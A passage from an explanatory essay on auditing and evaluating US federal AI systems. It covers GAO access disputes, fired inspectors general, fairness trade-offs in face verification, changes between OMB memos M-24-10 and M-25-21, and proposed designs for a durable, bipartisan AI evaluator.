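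Agencies resisted GAO under Biden too. His Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information on the federal student aid form, and GAO had to ask members of Congress to intervene. GAO's general counsel told NOTUS that GAO was still getting what it needed for most of its work. GAO also completed its audit of the IRS's AI in 2026, although a Democrat had requested it. The refusals seem to depend on how sensitive the subject is as well as on who asks.

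When GAO gets records, it sometimes clears the administration. On April 28, 2026, it published two reports on DOGE. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO checked sign-in logs and found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the systems they asked to access. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that the Treasury bureau handling federal payments had not fully applied its security controls to the DOGE team. Critics would have more reason to believe a GAO finding like the one on the labor board than an agency's own denial, but an agency that withholds its logs gives up the chance of getting one.

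### The inspectors general whom Trump fired

On January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office sent more than a dozen inspectors general a two-sentence email saying that Trump had removed them because of "changing priorities". The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, asked Trump for his reasons. Eight of the inspectors general sued, including those at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

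In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by firing inspectors general, a violation she called "obvious" (Law360, *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al*, 2025). But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that missing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). Trump could also have given notice and fired them again a month later.

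Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026 the Court reversed the lower court's judgment for the commissioner, holding that the president must be able to remove his subordinates (Supreme Court, 2026). The inspectors general's case resumed in July, but even if they win, they will probably receive back pay rather than return to their jobs.

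The notice rule therefore gives Congress warning of a firing but can't prevent one. An office can still publish critical reports after its inspector general is fired. The critical reports on VA's chat tools and the SBA's AI governance came out in 2026, after Trump had fired both agencies' inspectors general and nominated replacements.

The firings of inspectors general may hurt the credibility of favorable reports more than that of critical ones. Trump's nominee for inspector general at the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman, so Democrats would probably discount a report from him that praised the department. But Republicans would find a critical report from a Trump appointee unusually hard to dismiss.

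### Agreeing on the test but not on what counts as failure

Suppose an agency checks the faces of people logging in to a benefits website. Of 10,000 honest claimants, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. The software wrongly refuses 1 percent of group A and 4 percent of group B, which is 80 people in each group and 1.6 percent overall. The vendor offers to loosen the matching threshold for group B. That would cut the group's wrong refusals to 1 percent, or 20 people, but let more impostors through.

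Two evaluators could accept all these figures and disagree about which version fails. One might fail the original because honest people in group B are four times as likely to lose access. The other might pass the original and fail the adjusted version because it treats people differently according to their group. Both might accept an algorithm that made fewer errors for everyone, but there may not be one.

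Federal policy has moved from the first position toward the second. Biden's memorandum on agency AI, M-24-10, told agencies to look for significant disparities between groups and reduce them. Trump's replacement, M-25-21, asks them to address unlawful discrimination, which is narrower. An April 2025 executive order also told agencies to stop enforcing, as far as possible, rules that treat unequal effects alone as discrimination.

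In July 2025 Trump added a new criterion with the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The large language models that agencies buy, which power chatbots, must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. They must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI", as quoted in Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*. The order does not cover face recognition or systems that score benefit claims.

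OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules in December. Vendors that want contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

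Testing for political slant is reasonable, since neither party would want a government chatbot that favored the other. An evaluator could ask the chatbot matching questions about Republicans and Democrats and compare the answers. The problem is the order's definition, because its example of dogma is something Republicans oppose. The order's two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, can also conflict. When the America.gov chatbot contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, it met the first, but a Trump supporter could have said that it failed the second.

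### What survived the change from Biden to Trump

When OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, the federal chief information officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slowing agencies' use of AI (White House, 2025), but the new memo kept most of the testing rules.

| | Biden's M-24-10 (March 2024) | Trump's M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Every year | Every year |
| Testing before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
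| Impact assessment | Purpose, data and risks, with a separate in-house review | The same subjects plus costs, an in-house reviewer's comments and a signature accepting the risk |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, tells OMB and publishes a summary | The same |
| Differences between groups | Look for disparities and reduce them | Address unlawful discrimination |
| People harmed by a decision | Notice, appeal and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Appeal, where appropriate |
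| Pilots | No general exemption | Small pilots exempt |

Even the grounds for a waiver are the same. A chief AI officer must find that following the rule would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations. The main provisions lost are those that gave individuals information or choices.

Legislation explains part of the continuity. The inventory and the agencies' compliance plans rest on laws that Trump signed in 2020 and Biden signed in 2022, so neither president could drop these requirements by memorandum. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) describes documents like M-24-10 as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. Such documents are easy to replace, and M-24-10 lasted just over a year. The testing rules may also have survived because they let agencies evaluate themselves, which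 threatens neither party's officials.

Compliance is less impressive. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 of the compliance plans that agencies were supposed to publish by the end of September 2025. None reported an approved waiver. Four agencies said they had found no AI use that needed one, but the rest left this unclear. The plans therefore don't show whether agencies were following the rules or not reporting exceptions.

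### Four designs that could outlast an election

Congress could set the criteria for evaluating government AI before the 2028 election, including the maximum error rate for a type of system and the groups to compare. Neither party would know whose agencies the rules would bind, so each would have some reason to make them fair. Similarly, Colorado election officials decide how much risk of missing a wrong result they will accept before they check a sample of the ballots. However, a fixed limit can become outdated as the technology improves, and legislators may agree only on vague wording. The criteria would need to be in a statute because a memorandum would be too easy to replace. To pass before the election, the statute would have to satisfy both a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

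An audit request signed by members of both parties would defeat the objection that NOAA raised. In November 2024, twelve senators from both parties asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to examine the face scans at airports, and he opened an audit early in 2025. No Republican requested the DOGE audit. But requiring joint signatures would give the president's party a veto, and its members have shown little interest in signing anything about ICE. Joint requests work better as an option that adds credibility than as a condition for starting an audit.

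An auditor could have the power to examine, without a committee's consent, any system that passed a risk threshold, such as a million people affected or a sudden rise in successful appeals. This would reach systems like VA's chat tools, which neither party had attacked, and make it harder to accuse the auditor of choosing targets for political reasons. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which chooses its own subjects, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six fell short of basic requirements.

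The audit trigger must not depend on the high-impact label, because agencies could avoid audits by dropping it. The number of people a system affects is harder to manipulate, though agencies would first have to report it. Auditors would also need enough staff. If they picked 22 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory at random each year, the chance of auditing a given system at least once in a four-year presidential term would be 1 − (423/445)⁴, or about 18 percent. Giving the largest systems a higher chance would make better use of the same staff. An agency could still refuse to hand over its records, whatever triggered the audit.

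Evaluators should publish error rates by group, as NIST did in 2019 for face recognition algorithms. It reported false match rates by sex, age and race or country of birth. For many algorithms, some groups' rates were 10 to 100 times as high as others', while some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. Buyers could use the results to choose a better product without first agreeing on what counts as discrimination.

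Agencies could also report error rates for groups that matter to each party, such as rural claimants, small business owners and naturalized citizens. However, results for small groups are uncertain. If a test finds 5 errors among 500 people, the measured rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 2.3 percent. Reporting by race also requires an agency to collect or estimate people's race, which many people in both parties may dislike.

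Britain has the closest working example of compulsory publication, though it doesn't go as far. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record of how each significant tool works, how staff use it, what data it relies on and what risks it carries. A Conservative government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2024, and Labour kept it after winning power that year. But departments write their own records and were slow to start publishing them. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 in January 2025.

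### Where to put a permanent evaluator

A new evaluation body could combine these designs, but Congress would have to decide which branch it belongs to. A commission in the executive branch could have the power to make an agency switch off a dangerous system. Giving both parties seats on it would once have made it look neutral, but after *Slaughter* a president could probably remove the other party's members. Something similar has already happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

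A body that belongs to Congress, like GAO, doesn't depend on the president, but it can only report and can't order agencies to act. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give the power to carry out laws to an official it can remove. An evaluator with the power to stop an AI system therefore depends on the president.

Congress might still protect career evaluators inside departments. An 1886 decision lets it limit the removal of lower-ranking officials whom department heads appoint. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district judge ruled in 2026 that this protection survives *Slaughter*. The administration disputes that, and Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon. Even if the protection holds, an evaluator's boss could overrule the findings, so the law would also have to require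 publishing them.

Dividing the work among existing bodies may be more realistic than creating a new one. NIST could design the tests, GAO could choose the systems and check that agencies ran the tests honestly, and inspectors general could follow up on failures. GAO is the only one of these bodies that a president can't direct, so its access to records matters most. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 already includes assessing the use and oversight of AI, Will reported, but departures have hit its IT unit hard.
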